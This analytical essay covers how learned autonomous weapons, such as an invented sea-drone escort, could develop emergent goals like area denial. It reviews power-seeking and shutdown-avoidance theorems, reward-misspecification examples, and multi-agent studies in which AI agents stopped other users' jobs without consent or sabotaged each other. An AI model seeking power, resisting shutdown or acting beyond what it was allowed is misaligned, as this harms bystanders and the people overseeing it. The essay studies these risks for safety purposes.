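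Second, training has to give enough weight to penalties that are minutes away. A boat doing 40 knots needs about eight minutes to cover 10 km. If the drones choose an action once a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a 100-point penalty eight minutes away counts for less than one point now, so giving up 5 points now to avoid it would lower the total discounted score. Lockheed's dogfighting program, which discounted almost everything beyond a few seconds, would never have learned to clear a strait. Engineers training an escort would probably set γ much closer to 1, since a convoy takes hours to pass.

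The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the drones would keep enforcing the zone after the last convoy has left. With no merchant ships to intrude on, p is zero and every engagement loses 5 points. The wide zone alone is a drastic method that results from reward misspecification. It would become an emergent goal only with a further fault, such as goal misgeneralisation, which could occur if every simulated run included a convoy.

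### Vessels missing from the simulator

The chances of 8% and 3% depend on the traffic the engineers put in the simulator. Suppose they included merchant ships, enemy attack boats and a few stray yachts, but no fishing boats or neutral warships, so that half of the small boats coming within 15 km in training were attackers. The trained policy would treat a small boat at that distance as if it had a 50% chance of intruding, ten times the threshold, and the zone would extend as far as the drones' sensors and weapons could reach.

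In the real strait, perhaps one small boat in 500 is hostile. On the engineers' scale, drones that engaged all 500 would lose 2,500 points, 25 times the 100 they would lose by staying in port and letting every boat pass.

The effect of leaving neutral warships out of training is hard to predict. A neutral warship might shadow the convoy at 12 km for hours without attacking or leaving. The drones never encountered that pattern in training, and a network might respond to an unfamiliar pattern by attacking or by doing nothing. The reward also subtracts the same 5 points for engaging a frigate as for engaging a dinghy, although the frigate can shoot back and belongs to a government. This omission could therefore make the drones too aggressive or too passive, and only the first would lead to area denial. Leaving out the fishing boats has a more predictable effect, because almost every small boat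 the drones encountered in training was an enemy.

The remedy may be as simple as it was for the CoinRun agent, and adding a modest number of simulated trawlers to the training might be enough. But developers are more likely to think of including a fishing fleet than a boat full of refugees or a third country's coastguard cutter answering a distress call.

### Control of space as a means to many ends

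Water clear of other vessels makes a drone's task easier, whether it is guarding ships, mapping the seabed or just staying afloat. Philosophers call something that is useful for a very wide range of further goals a convergent instrumental goal. If such goals exist, an observer could predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates, and suggests that many of the proposed examples, such as survival, resources and information, are forms of power.

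Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent in a finite Markov decision process, which has a fixed list of states, a fixed list of actions, and a probability for where each action leads from each state. The agent's reward depends on its state. They take any reward function, shuffle its values among the states, and ask what the best policy does under most of the shuffles.

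Suppose, for example, that a drone can end up permanently in one of four conditions: shut down, or patrolling the north, middle or south of a strait. Four different rewards can be assigned to these conditions in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a drone that maximises its long-run average reward stays switched on. With 99 stretches of water to patrol instead of three, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one of every hundred assignments.

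The main theorem generalises this. Take two sets of long-run outcomes, where swapping some labels would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, and where neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes that could be best under some reward. Then at least as many shuffles lead the best policy into the larger set as into the smaller. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s as

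POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

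The proof relies on demanding assumptions: an optimal policy, a finite world that the agent observes completely, and, for the main theorem, an agent that maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future. A companion result applies to every discount factor but requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but acknowledge that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

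The gap is bigger for area denial, because the theorem concerns the agent's own options and doesn't show that an agent would take options away from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone. Some of their reasoning even suggests restraint. They suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities open. Sinking a ship and using up a missile are also irreversible, so the same reasoning may weigh against attacking early.

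Later work relaxed some of the conditions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirements of optimality and full observation. They showed that a decision-making process need only be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered an agent that can avoid shutdown in a new situation after training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent could revisit indefinitely leaves every reward in the training data unchanged. Training therefore can't settle which version of the rewards the agent will act on, and the repeatable reward outweighs the one-off reward if the discount factor is high enough. This is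 close to the ambiguity in the invented strait, where training never covered what to do without a convoy, but it again concerns avoiding shutdown rather than keeping others out.

### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results like these are little help in predicting what a given agent will do, because an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. Thorstad compares this to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values the person places on the two outcomes would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one, and adding more possible crimes doesn't make it more likely. An agent's likely behaviour depends on how it came to have its values, and the theorem contains no model of training.

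Thorstad also describes a case in which the theorem gives an absurd result. The single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that an agent would do best by going there under most reward functions. Either adding Dreamland is an easy technical fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. The same doubt applies to the 99 stretches of water above, because dividing the strait into more patrol boxes changes the count without changing the drones.

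Thorstad also argues that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The invented drones have only a 5-point penalty to restrain them.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, but closing a strait for a week requires far less. Some of his reassurances also apply poorly to weapons. He points out that language models have a good grasp of moral reasons and that many examples of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple systems. A policy trained from scratch on ship positions is a simple system with no grasp of moral reasons. But the objection about shuffling seems right to me for weapons too. Engineers don't choose a reward at random, as Turner and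 colleagues acknowledge, and we can learn more about the drones from the penalties of 100 and 5 than from any count of possible rewards.

Tarsney is more sympathetic, seeing "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so the idea often can't be used to predict what an agent will do without some knowledge of its final goals. The drones' choice between close escort and clearing the strait may well be such a case. Clearing the strait gives them room to manoeuvre, but close escort saves fuel and missiles, so which option leaves them more powerful depends on what they are trying to do. Tarsney thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is far beyond any sea drone.

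### Hide-and-seek

There is some experimental evidence that trained agents learn to shut others out. In 2019 OpenAI researchers had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had a head start while the seekers could not move. Any agent could lock an object in place, and only that agent's team could then unlock it. According to OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, the hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. Agents lost points for straying too far from the play area, but no part of the reward was tied to the boxes or ramps.

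*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes six phases of strategy and counter-strategy that emerged over hundreds of millions of games. At first, the hiders simply ran and the seekers chased them. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box in the arena before building. The researchers had not known that their environment made some of these strategies possible.

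The last step resembles area denial, since the hiders locked everything the seekers could use, including boxes they didn't need themselves. However, they did it to stay hidden, which was their assigned objective, so it counts as a surprising method. A test of whether locking had become a goal in its own right would be to put the hiders in an arena without seekers and see whether they still did it.

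OpenAI also trained agents in the same kind of environment with no opponents and a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Those agents pushed objects around with no apparent purpose. This suggests that the competing teams learned to shut others out mainly because of the contest between them, and much less because controlling objects is generally useful. A weapons simulator will nearly always include an opponent, so it will have the competition that seems to encourage this behavior.

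Scale also mattered, because runs that learned from smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps in the time allowed. When OpenAI tested the trained agents on new tasks, their skill at moving objects gave them only a modest advantage. This counts against the scenario of the hypothetical drones, which would have to keep their skills in new conditions.

Agents may learn to keep others out even without direct opponents. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let agents learn independently while drawing on a shared resource, as fishing crews do, and examined how exclusion was related to inequality and to how well the resource lasted. Ships competing for room in a channel are in a somewhat similar situation, although none of the agents in the study was a guard.

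### Mines and other planned denial

Armed forces have long used unattended machines to close off areas. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, calls mines some of the oldest weapons with autonomous characteristics. Experts disagree on whether mines count as autonomous weapons, because a mine cannot move in search of a target. More advanced mines come closer to being autonomous weapons. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, rested on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. Its designers made it ignore surface ships. It helped close the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to Soviet submarines.

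Deveraux treats "terrain denial" as a standing military mission and proposes a modern version, a minefield in the air. Loitering munitions would circle over a defined area with a set list of targets. Operators might limit them to armoured or tracked vehicles, or have them watch a supply road and attack only bulk fuel carriers or groups of three or more vehicles. A commander could switch the minefield off to let friendly or neutral traffic through, move it elsewhere, or end it without leaving unexploded mines behind. If the radio links failed, the munitions could keep operating on their own, and Deveraux acknowledges that they might then strike without anyone knowing.

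This minefield and the hypothetical drones might look the same from a distance, but somebody drew the minefield's boundary, so its owner can map it, announce it and end it. Even when an army lays mines secretly, someone on its side knows roughly where they are. There is no such map of an emergent zone, whose edge lies wherever a learned estimate crosses a threshold and may shift with a vessel's size or speed, or with the weather. The owner can't warn ships away from a zone it doesn't know about, and it gave no order that it could cancel. Engineers who suspected the fault could run the same policy in a simulator, place boats at different distances and record which ones it attacked. That would give them an approximate map, but only after the damage had begun. If the drones still obeyed a recall, the owner could use it to end the zone, but would lose the escort too.

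Planned denial also suggests a safeguard. Engineers could add a hand-written rule that forbids firing on anything more than 3 km from a merchant ship. The hypothetical drones then could not fire on vessels 10 km from the convoy, whatever they had learned, and without a convoy they could not fire at all. A rule that only kept the drones close to the convoy would be weaker, because their weapons might reach much further. Neither rule would stop a drone from ramming a boat or blocking its way, so engineers would have to forbid those actions separately.

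In the 1990s, the US Air Force and Army worked on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which would search an area for vehicles and attack them. Deveraux quotes Robert Work as saying that it passed its tests but never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A commander decides how large an area a planned weapon searches and for how long, but in the invented strait both the area and the duration would grow without anyone deciding to extend them.

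### Fuel, ammunition and the length of the blockade

A sceptic could reply that any such zone would be small and short-lived, and rough figures for the invented strait support this. A circle with a radius of 10 km has a perimeter of about 63 km, so twenty drones would each have to watch about 3 km of it. If each drone carries six missiles and the group fires one missile at each of 40 vessels a day, they run out after three days. If their fuel lasts four days, the zone can't last longer than that even if they never fire. A battery-powered quadcopter could hold an area for much less time, and a one-way attack drone can't hold one at all.

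The objection is weaker if the drones can be resupplied. If each returns to port for one day after every four at sea, sixteen of the twenty are always out, and each has about 4 km to watch. The owner would keep refuelling and rearming them because it still thinks of them as escorts. Deveraux notes that older searching weapons were too expensive to waste on areas that might be empty, but that it is becoming feasible to build ones that return for reuse or are cheap enough to expend by the hundred. The time a resupplied swarm could hold the strait would depend mainly on how quickly its owner noticed the problem.

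The estimate of 40 shots a day is probably too high as well. Minefields close channels mostly because captains avoid them. Similarly, after two or three sinkings, few fishing crews would come near the strait, so the drones could keep it empty for a long time with very little ammunition.

Undersea weapons avoid much of the fuel problem. A machine that lies on the seabed and listens, as the CAPTOR did, uses little energy while it waits. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines American attack submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet in the South China Sea. Fighting destroys the satellites that link them to their commanders. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, but one submersible doesn't receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser. That submersible is following a deliberate order that is out of date, but an emergent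 goal in such a machine could last just as long and would be just as hard to stop.

The objection is strong for most of the drones now in use, but weak for crewless boats with a base nearby or vehicles that wait underwater. Even keeping others out for three days might matter in a crisis.

### Other objectives the drones might learn

Area denial is a plausible emergent goal for a guard weapon, but no study has shown that it is the most likely one. It looks feasible to train many simulated escorts with slightly different rewards and count how many end up keeping other vessels out of the water around them, but researchers have not run this experiment.

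Small changes to the invented reward would produce different behavior. If it deducted 150 points for an engagement and 100 for an intrusion, the best policy would be never to engage anyone, and the drones would be useless as guards. If the engineers gave a bonus for each attacker driven off, the drones might learn to let attackers come close first, or to drive off the same boat again and again, much as the CoastRunners boat kept hitting the same targets. With a penalty for losing drones, they could learn to hide behind the merchant ships.

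The theorem on power doesn't specifically predict area denial either. It most directly predicts that agents avoid shutdown and destruction. A lightly built sea drone may do that most easily by keeping away from anything armed, which would leave the convoy unprotected and the strait open.

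## What happens when the learned systems of two sides meet

Fishing boats can do little about an armed drone except leave, but a hostile navy may have drones of its own. Each group of drones then reacts to what the other does. Engineers can understand every machine involved and still fail to foresee what the machines will do together, even within a single swarm that faces no opponent.

### Behaviour that belongs to no single machine

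Suppose every boat in a group follows two rules: keep at least 2 km from the nearest other boat, and turn towards any vessel within 3 km. One boat following these rules is a harmless patrol. Ten can end up strung out across a 20 km channel so that no vessel gets past without one of them turning towards it, although none has a rule about closing channels. If each boat also goes on alert when its neighbour does, one false alarm can travel along the whole line.

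In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Klare worries about this kind of "emergent behaviour", in which interactions among simpler parts produce larger patterns. Klare expects commanders to give a swarm an objective, such as destroying every enemy radar within certain coordinates, and let the machines work out the tactics among themselves. The machines might choose tactics that nobody programmed into them, including attacks on communications facilities that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

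Part of Klare's concern is well supported, since OpenAI's hide-and-seek teams found joint tactics that their designers hadn't known were possible. But Klare also asks whether a swarm's "group-mind" might override an instruction to return to base when communications fail, and offers no mechanism for that. If engineers write the return rule as separate code that takes over the steering, the learned policies cannot overrule it. In addition, most of what Klare describes is a surprising method rather than an emergent goal.

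Machines that run the same policy also tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to share a system with limited capacity but could not coordinate. They all started asking for access many times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Those agents were language models, but the problem may be worse for drones carrying identical copies of one network, because a glint of sunlight that fools one drone could fool every drone that sees it.

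### A two-line model of two sides

A very simple model shows what can happen when two such groups, A and B, face each other. Each side's "activity" is something like the number of shots it fires in a round.

A's next level = 1 + a × (B's last level)

B's next level = 1 + b × (A's last level)

The constant, 1 here, is what a side does regardless of its opponent. The factors a and b measure how strongly each side responds to the other. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with similar equations.

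If both sides start at zero and both factors are 0.8, activity goes from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 and eventually settles at 5, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. If both factors are 1.2, activity grows from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64, reaches 26 by the tenth round and 187 by the twentieth, and never stops growing.

Activity settles at a stable level only if the product a × b is below 1. An extra unit of activity by A adds b units to B's next level, which then adds a × b units to A's level a round later. If a × b is below 1, these increases shrink each round until they disappear, so one side can overreact without causing runaway escalation. With a at 1.5 and b at 0.6, the product is 0.9, and activity settles at 25 for A and 16 for B, which is high but stable. If b rises to 0.7, the product is 1.05 and activity grows without limit.

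An emergent goal can raise a side's constant or its reaction factor in this model. If A's drones start closing off water for no military reason, A's constant rises. If it rises from 1 to 5 while both factors stay at 0.8, A settles at about 16 and B at about 14, where both were at 5 before. The fault added 4 units, and the mutual reaction turned them into increases of about 11 for A and 9 for B. That escalation is serious, but it levels off. A fault that also made A's drones respond more violently to every approach would raise the factor a, which could push the product of the two factors above 1, where escalation no longer levels off.

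### The $23 million book

The model fits one real case almost perfectly. In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out the reason for the high price by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

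Both sellers were using pricing programs. About once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered one. The constants are zero here, and the factors multiply to 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. So the price rose by 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Eight more rounds at this rate, starting from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on the second day, give a price within $50 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93.

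Each pricing program worked as intended, and one of them always undercut its rival. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either would have set a sensible price and kept it. The price spiral ended on 19 April, when somebody apparently noticed and one price dropped to $106.23. It had lasted for days because neither seller was paying attention. Nobody bought the book, so the spiral did no harm.

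### The flash crash of 2010

A more serious case happened on 6 May 2010. American share indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official findings reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Regulators traced the start to one firm that used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, one of the regulators' commissioners, valued the contracts at over $4 billion and said there was no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and buyers were already scarce.

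According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Its own sales, and the trading they set off, therefore counted towards the volume that determined its next sales. If each contract it sold led to more than about eleven contracts of trading within a minute, that alone would make it sell faster and faster.

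In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. Programs that had worked alongside each other on ordinary days met an unusually large sale, and their usual behavior didn't prevent a crash.

At 2:45:28 p.m., when the price was at its low for the day, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete them (IFM, 2011). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then stabilised and began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. The timing suggests that five seconds was long enough to break the loop, though one episode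 can't prove it.

### Swarms facing each other in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use both the book and the crash to argue that autonomous weapons endanger crisis stability. They imagine two states that think war might break out and have deployed swarms close to each other. A swarm that waits could be destroyed before it acts, so its software has to evade or counter-attack within a split second. A reflection that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a simple malfunction could then start the shooting.

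Altmann and Sauer compare this with the Cold War, when both superpowers' warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused one, and a training tape fed into the system by accident caused another. People checked and found the mistakes, partly because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries have a strong incentive to remove this delay, since the faster swarm wins.

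Even rare false alarms add up when many drones are operating. Suppose each drone has one every 10,000 hours, which would be excellent performance. With 100 drones on each side, there would be a false alarm about every 50 hours, or roughly 14 in a month-long standoff. Most might have no consequences. But the two-line model leaves out the fact that a weapon's response can be all or nothing. A drone may do nothing until its threat estimate crosses a threshold and then fire, leaving the other side with a real attack to respond to.

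Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to make deliberate first strikes more attractive, because the machines are cheap, put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. But they say these escalatory mechanisms don't take effect if only one side has such weapons. In the model, an opponent whose forces don't react automatically has a factor of zero, at least at the speed of software.

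The evidence is the weak part of the argument. The textbook and futures-market cases show that automated loops occur, but not how strongly two navies' systems would react to each other. There is no well-documented public case of opposing learned weapons driving each other into a fight. Some evidence suggests that using drones could dampen escalation, because officers in wargames that The Forge cites retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. A drone's software would respond with similar restraint only if its designers had programmed or trained it to do so.

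A drone can start an escalation loop even at human speed. In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. According to The Forge, the exchange went on until Russia intervened. Each step gave the governments involved, and Russia, a chance to stop the exchange.

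### Testing without the opponent

Testing one's weapons against the enemy's before deploying them is an obvious remedy, but it would require the enemy's cooperation. DARPA could run a similar test in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where rival teams entered their programs in one simulator, because the teams had all agreed to take part. Altmann and Sauer argue that no state would let outsiders inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

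A navy can still test its drones against copies of themselves, or against its best guess at the other side's, but such tests measure only one of the two factors. In the earlier example, A's engineers could know that their own factor is 1.5, but whether the standoff settles or keeps escalating depends on whether B's is 0.6 or 0.7, which B has good reason to hide. Watching B's drones in peacetime helps only if they behave the same way in a crisis, and B could update them overnight.

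Learned policies make behavior even harder to predict, because an unfamiliar opponent takes them outside their training conditions. The same is true of the opponent's policy, so two well-tested systems could meet in a situation that neither was trained or tested in.

Under this model, one side may still be able to prevent a loop on its own. If A holds its own factor to 0.5, the product stays below 1 as long as B's factor is below 2, so A needs to know only a rough upper limit on B's factor and nothing else about B's software. The drawback is that in a real attack, A's drones would fire one shot for every two from the other side and would probably lose. Altmann and Sauer would presumably say that no military under pressure will accept this handicap. Whether they are right seems to matter more than whether loops are possible in principle.

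### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can't yet study opposing weapons in public, but they have begun to measure how groups of AI agents behave. These agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same model, a manager who divided the work and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. With three of the models, the teams' programs caught 59, 36 and 35 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With two others, the difference was about 5 points or less. The model with the 59-point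 gap had a gap of only 3 points on another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the team shrank from 24 points to 4. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

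The general lesson applies fairly well to swarms: good results for one machine don't predict how nine will do, and a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on the next. The mechanism applies less well. The agents neglected safety partly because they had written instructions to work on one module, whereas a policy trained on ship positions has no instructions to interpret. The nine agents were also all on the same side, unlike the systems considered here.

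*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests a situation closer to rivalry. Several users each have their own agent, and the agents must share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings tested, the group generally did worse than a single agent acting for everyone. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared the computing budget, for example, they achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the single agent. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other.

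Some of what went wrong there would be alarming in a weapon. Agents built on several models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although Opus 5 agents never did. Inaction was a more common failure. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. A stalled swarm may lose a convoy but won't start a war. The users' wishes also allowed for a compromise, and the aims of two hostile navies may not.

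In an Anthropic experiment with incompatible goals, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other with growing aggression. This closely resembles the loop Altmann and Sauer fear. Yet 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Agents reached truces by leaving each other messages, cleaning up the damage and asking a human to step in. Opposing drones would normally have no shared channel for such messages and no human whom both sides obey.

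None of these studies involved weapons or policies trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. They are decent evidence that groups can fail in ways that tests of individual members don't predict, but weak evidence about how an armed group would fail.

### Travel time, ammunition and pauses

Prices can rise forever because changing a number uses up no supplies. Weapons need fuel and ammunition and have to travel, so no real fight can follow the 1.2 curve for long. If activity means missiles fired per round, a side with 120 missiles, the number the twenty invented sea drones carry together, runs out in the eleventh round.

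Eleven rounds could take minutes or days, depending on how far the boats must travel between exchanges. If they must cover 10 km at 40 knots before each one, the rounds take about an hour and a half, which is enough time for an officer to notice and perhaps for two governments to talk. If they must return to port to reload, the rounds take days. But if the swarms are already in range and their missiles fly 10 km in about half a minute, they use up their whole stock in six minutes. The objection is therefore strong for forces that start far apart but weak for the close standoff in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. A limited stock of missiles also restricts only the size of the fight. A government might go to war over two or three sunk ships, long before either side runs out of missiles.

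The other part of the reply is that engineers can build in pauses, as stock exchanges do. After the flash crash, American regulators required a five-minute halt in trading of any share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Altmann and Sauer answer that such a halt works because an authority over all the traders can stop them at once, and that states have no such authority above them.

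A pause by one side can be enough to end an escalating exchange. Suppose each side's activity in a round equals a constant of 1 plus 1.2 times the other side's activity in the previous round. Both sides have reached 26 in the tenth round when A's software drops back to its constant of 1 and waits for a human decision. B still answers A's last salvo, with about 32, but in the following round its activity falls to 2.2. So A can end the spiral alone if it is willing to take one more heavy blow without replying. If A paused after the second round, when both levels are at 2.2, that last blow would be only 3.6. To force an early pause, engineers could write a rule that stops a drone from firing again after its first shot until an officer approves.

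The calculation assumes that B's drones only react to what A does. If they are closing off the water because of an emergent goal, that activity comes from their constant, and they will continue however quietly A behaves.

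## How an adversary reads behaviour that its owner cannot explain

A weapon that fails at random usually looks broken. A drone with a jammed rudder goes round in circles, and one with a faulty sensor may fire at empty water. But a weapon that competently pursues the wrong objective does much the same thing every time it meets the same situation, so to an outside observer it looks as if it is carrying out its owner's policy.

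An adversary's reading also depends on whether the behaviour suits the owner. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) mentions Chinese chatbots that started calling the Communist Party "corrupt and incompetent" in 2017, until officials took them offline. Few people could have mistaken that for party policy. But a government might well want to close a strait to a rival during a crisis, so an adversary could more easily mistake an unintended closure for a deliberate one.

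### How far a closed strait should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In the invented strait, suppose the rival navy hears that the drones have fired on a boat, and considers just two explanations: a deliberate blockade or a malfunction. Its analysts put the chance of a blockade at 20%. They then see that the drones have closed the whole strait, which they would expect in 90% of deliberate blockades and 10% of malfunctions. The rule gives

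P(intent | closed strait) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

In a crisis, the analysts might start with a 50% probability of intent, and the same observation would raise it to 90%. The odds of intent rise ninefold in both cases because a closed strait is nine times as likely under a blockade as under a malfunction.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. Naval officers would probably base it on the malfunctions they know, such as engine failures and misread radar, which hardly ever close a strait. A fault in a learned objective could close one nearly every time. If the analysts thought such faults common enough to raise the figure to 45%, a closed strait would raise their estimate from 20% to only 33%, or from 50% to 67%. But there is no well-documented public case of such a fault in a fielded weapon, so they have no record from which to estimate the figure.

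The analysts could also mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. If they multiply the odds by nine again for a second day of closure, and again for a third, their estimate rises from 20% to over 99%. That is reasonable only if each day's malfunction is independent of the last, and drones that closed the strait on Monday because of a wrong objective will almost certainly do so on Tuesday too. The second day helps rule out a random fault, but hardly helps distinguish a wrong objective from a blockade.

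Sceptics can fairly point out that a competent intelligence service would look at more than the drones. A government that closes a strait on purpose will usually announce it, state its terms and let its own ships through. Suppose that only 20% of governments conducting a blockade would say nothing, compared with 95% of those whose drones had malfunctioned. Silence would then lower the analysts' estimate that the blockade was deliberate from 69% to 32%, or from 90% to 65% if they had started out more confident.

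Other signs could mislead them, though. The rival's satellites could see the owner still refuelling and rearming its supposed escorts.

### Closing the sea by machine as a deliberate signal

Military writers have already proposed weapons designed to behave much as the invented drones do. Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve captain, describes a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. The defending state tells the approaching force that it has switched the blockade to autonomous mode. Sacks suggests that announcing the switch could show determination, because humans would no longer decide whether to fire.

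How well this works depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has communicated clearly. Sacks considers the blockade most stable when both are true, because both sides then know where the red line is and what will happen if someone crosses it. If neither is true, both sides are unsure what the machines will do, which Sacks calls "brinkmanship deterrence". The situation in the invented strait is worse still, because the owner doesn't know there is a red line.

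Leys considers a similar device for Korea, with autonomous weapons that would strike North Korean targets once enough troops had crossed the demilitarised zone. To make the threat credible, the weapons would cut off contact with American commanders when deciding to strike, so that nobody could call them off. Leys warns that a glitch or a large military exercise could trigger them.

Neither proposal is evidence that any state has built such a system. But a naval analyst who knows this literature could easily explain drones that enforce a fixed distance and can't be recalled as deliberately designed to behave that way.

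### Why a denial may not be believed

The owner of the drones could tell its rival that something has gone wrong, but it might not be able to say what, because even engineers struggle to interpret a learned policy's decisions. In the first days, the owner's officers might honestly call the shootings self-defence, then blame a sensor, and finally admit that they don't know the cause. To the rival, this could look like a government changing its story.

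An audit trail explaining why an autonomous system acted as it did might help. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised the idea in 2016. Leys sees some merit in it but doubts that a report after the event is much use if the malfunction has already led to a conflict. If the cause was an emergent goal, the log might even look incriminating, because it would show working sensors, correctly identified boats and a series of decisions to fire, with no recorded error.

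To convince its rival, the owner might have to hand over the policy and the simulator used to train it, so that the rival's engineers could reproduce the fault. But those engineers could then also work out at what range the drones react and which approaches they miss. Sacks notes that states have an incentive to keep such information private, and that both Washington and Beijing have prioritised secrecy in developing these weapons.

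An owner with nothing to hide would give the same excuse as an aggressor. Suppose that 95% of governments with malfunctioning drones would deny ordering a blockade, and that 80% of governments conducting one would also deny it, to delay a response. A denial would then lower the rival analysts' estimate of the probability that the blockade was deliberate only from 69% to 65%, or from 90% to 88%.

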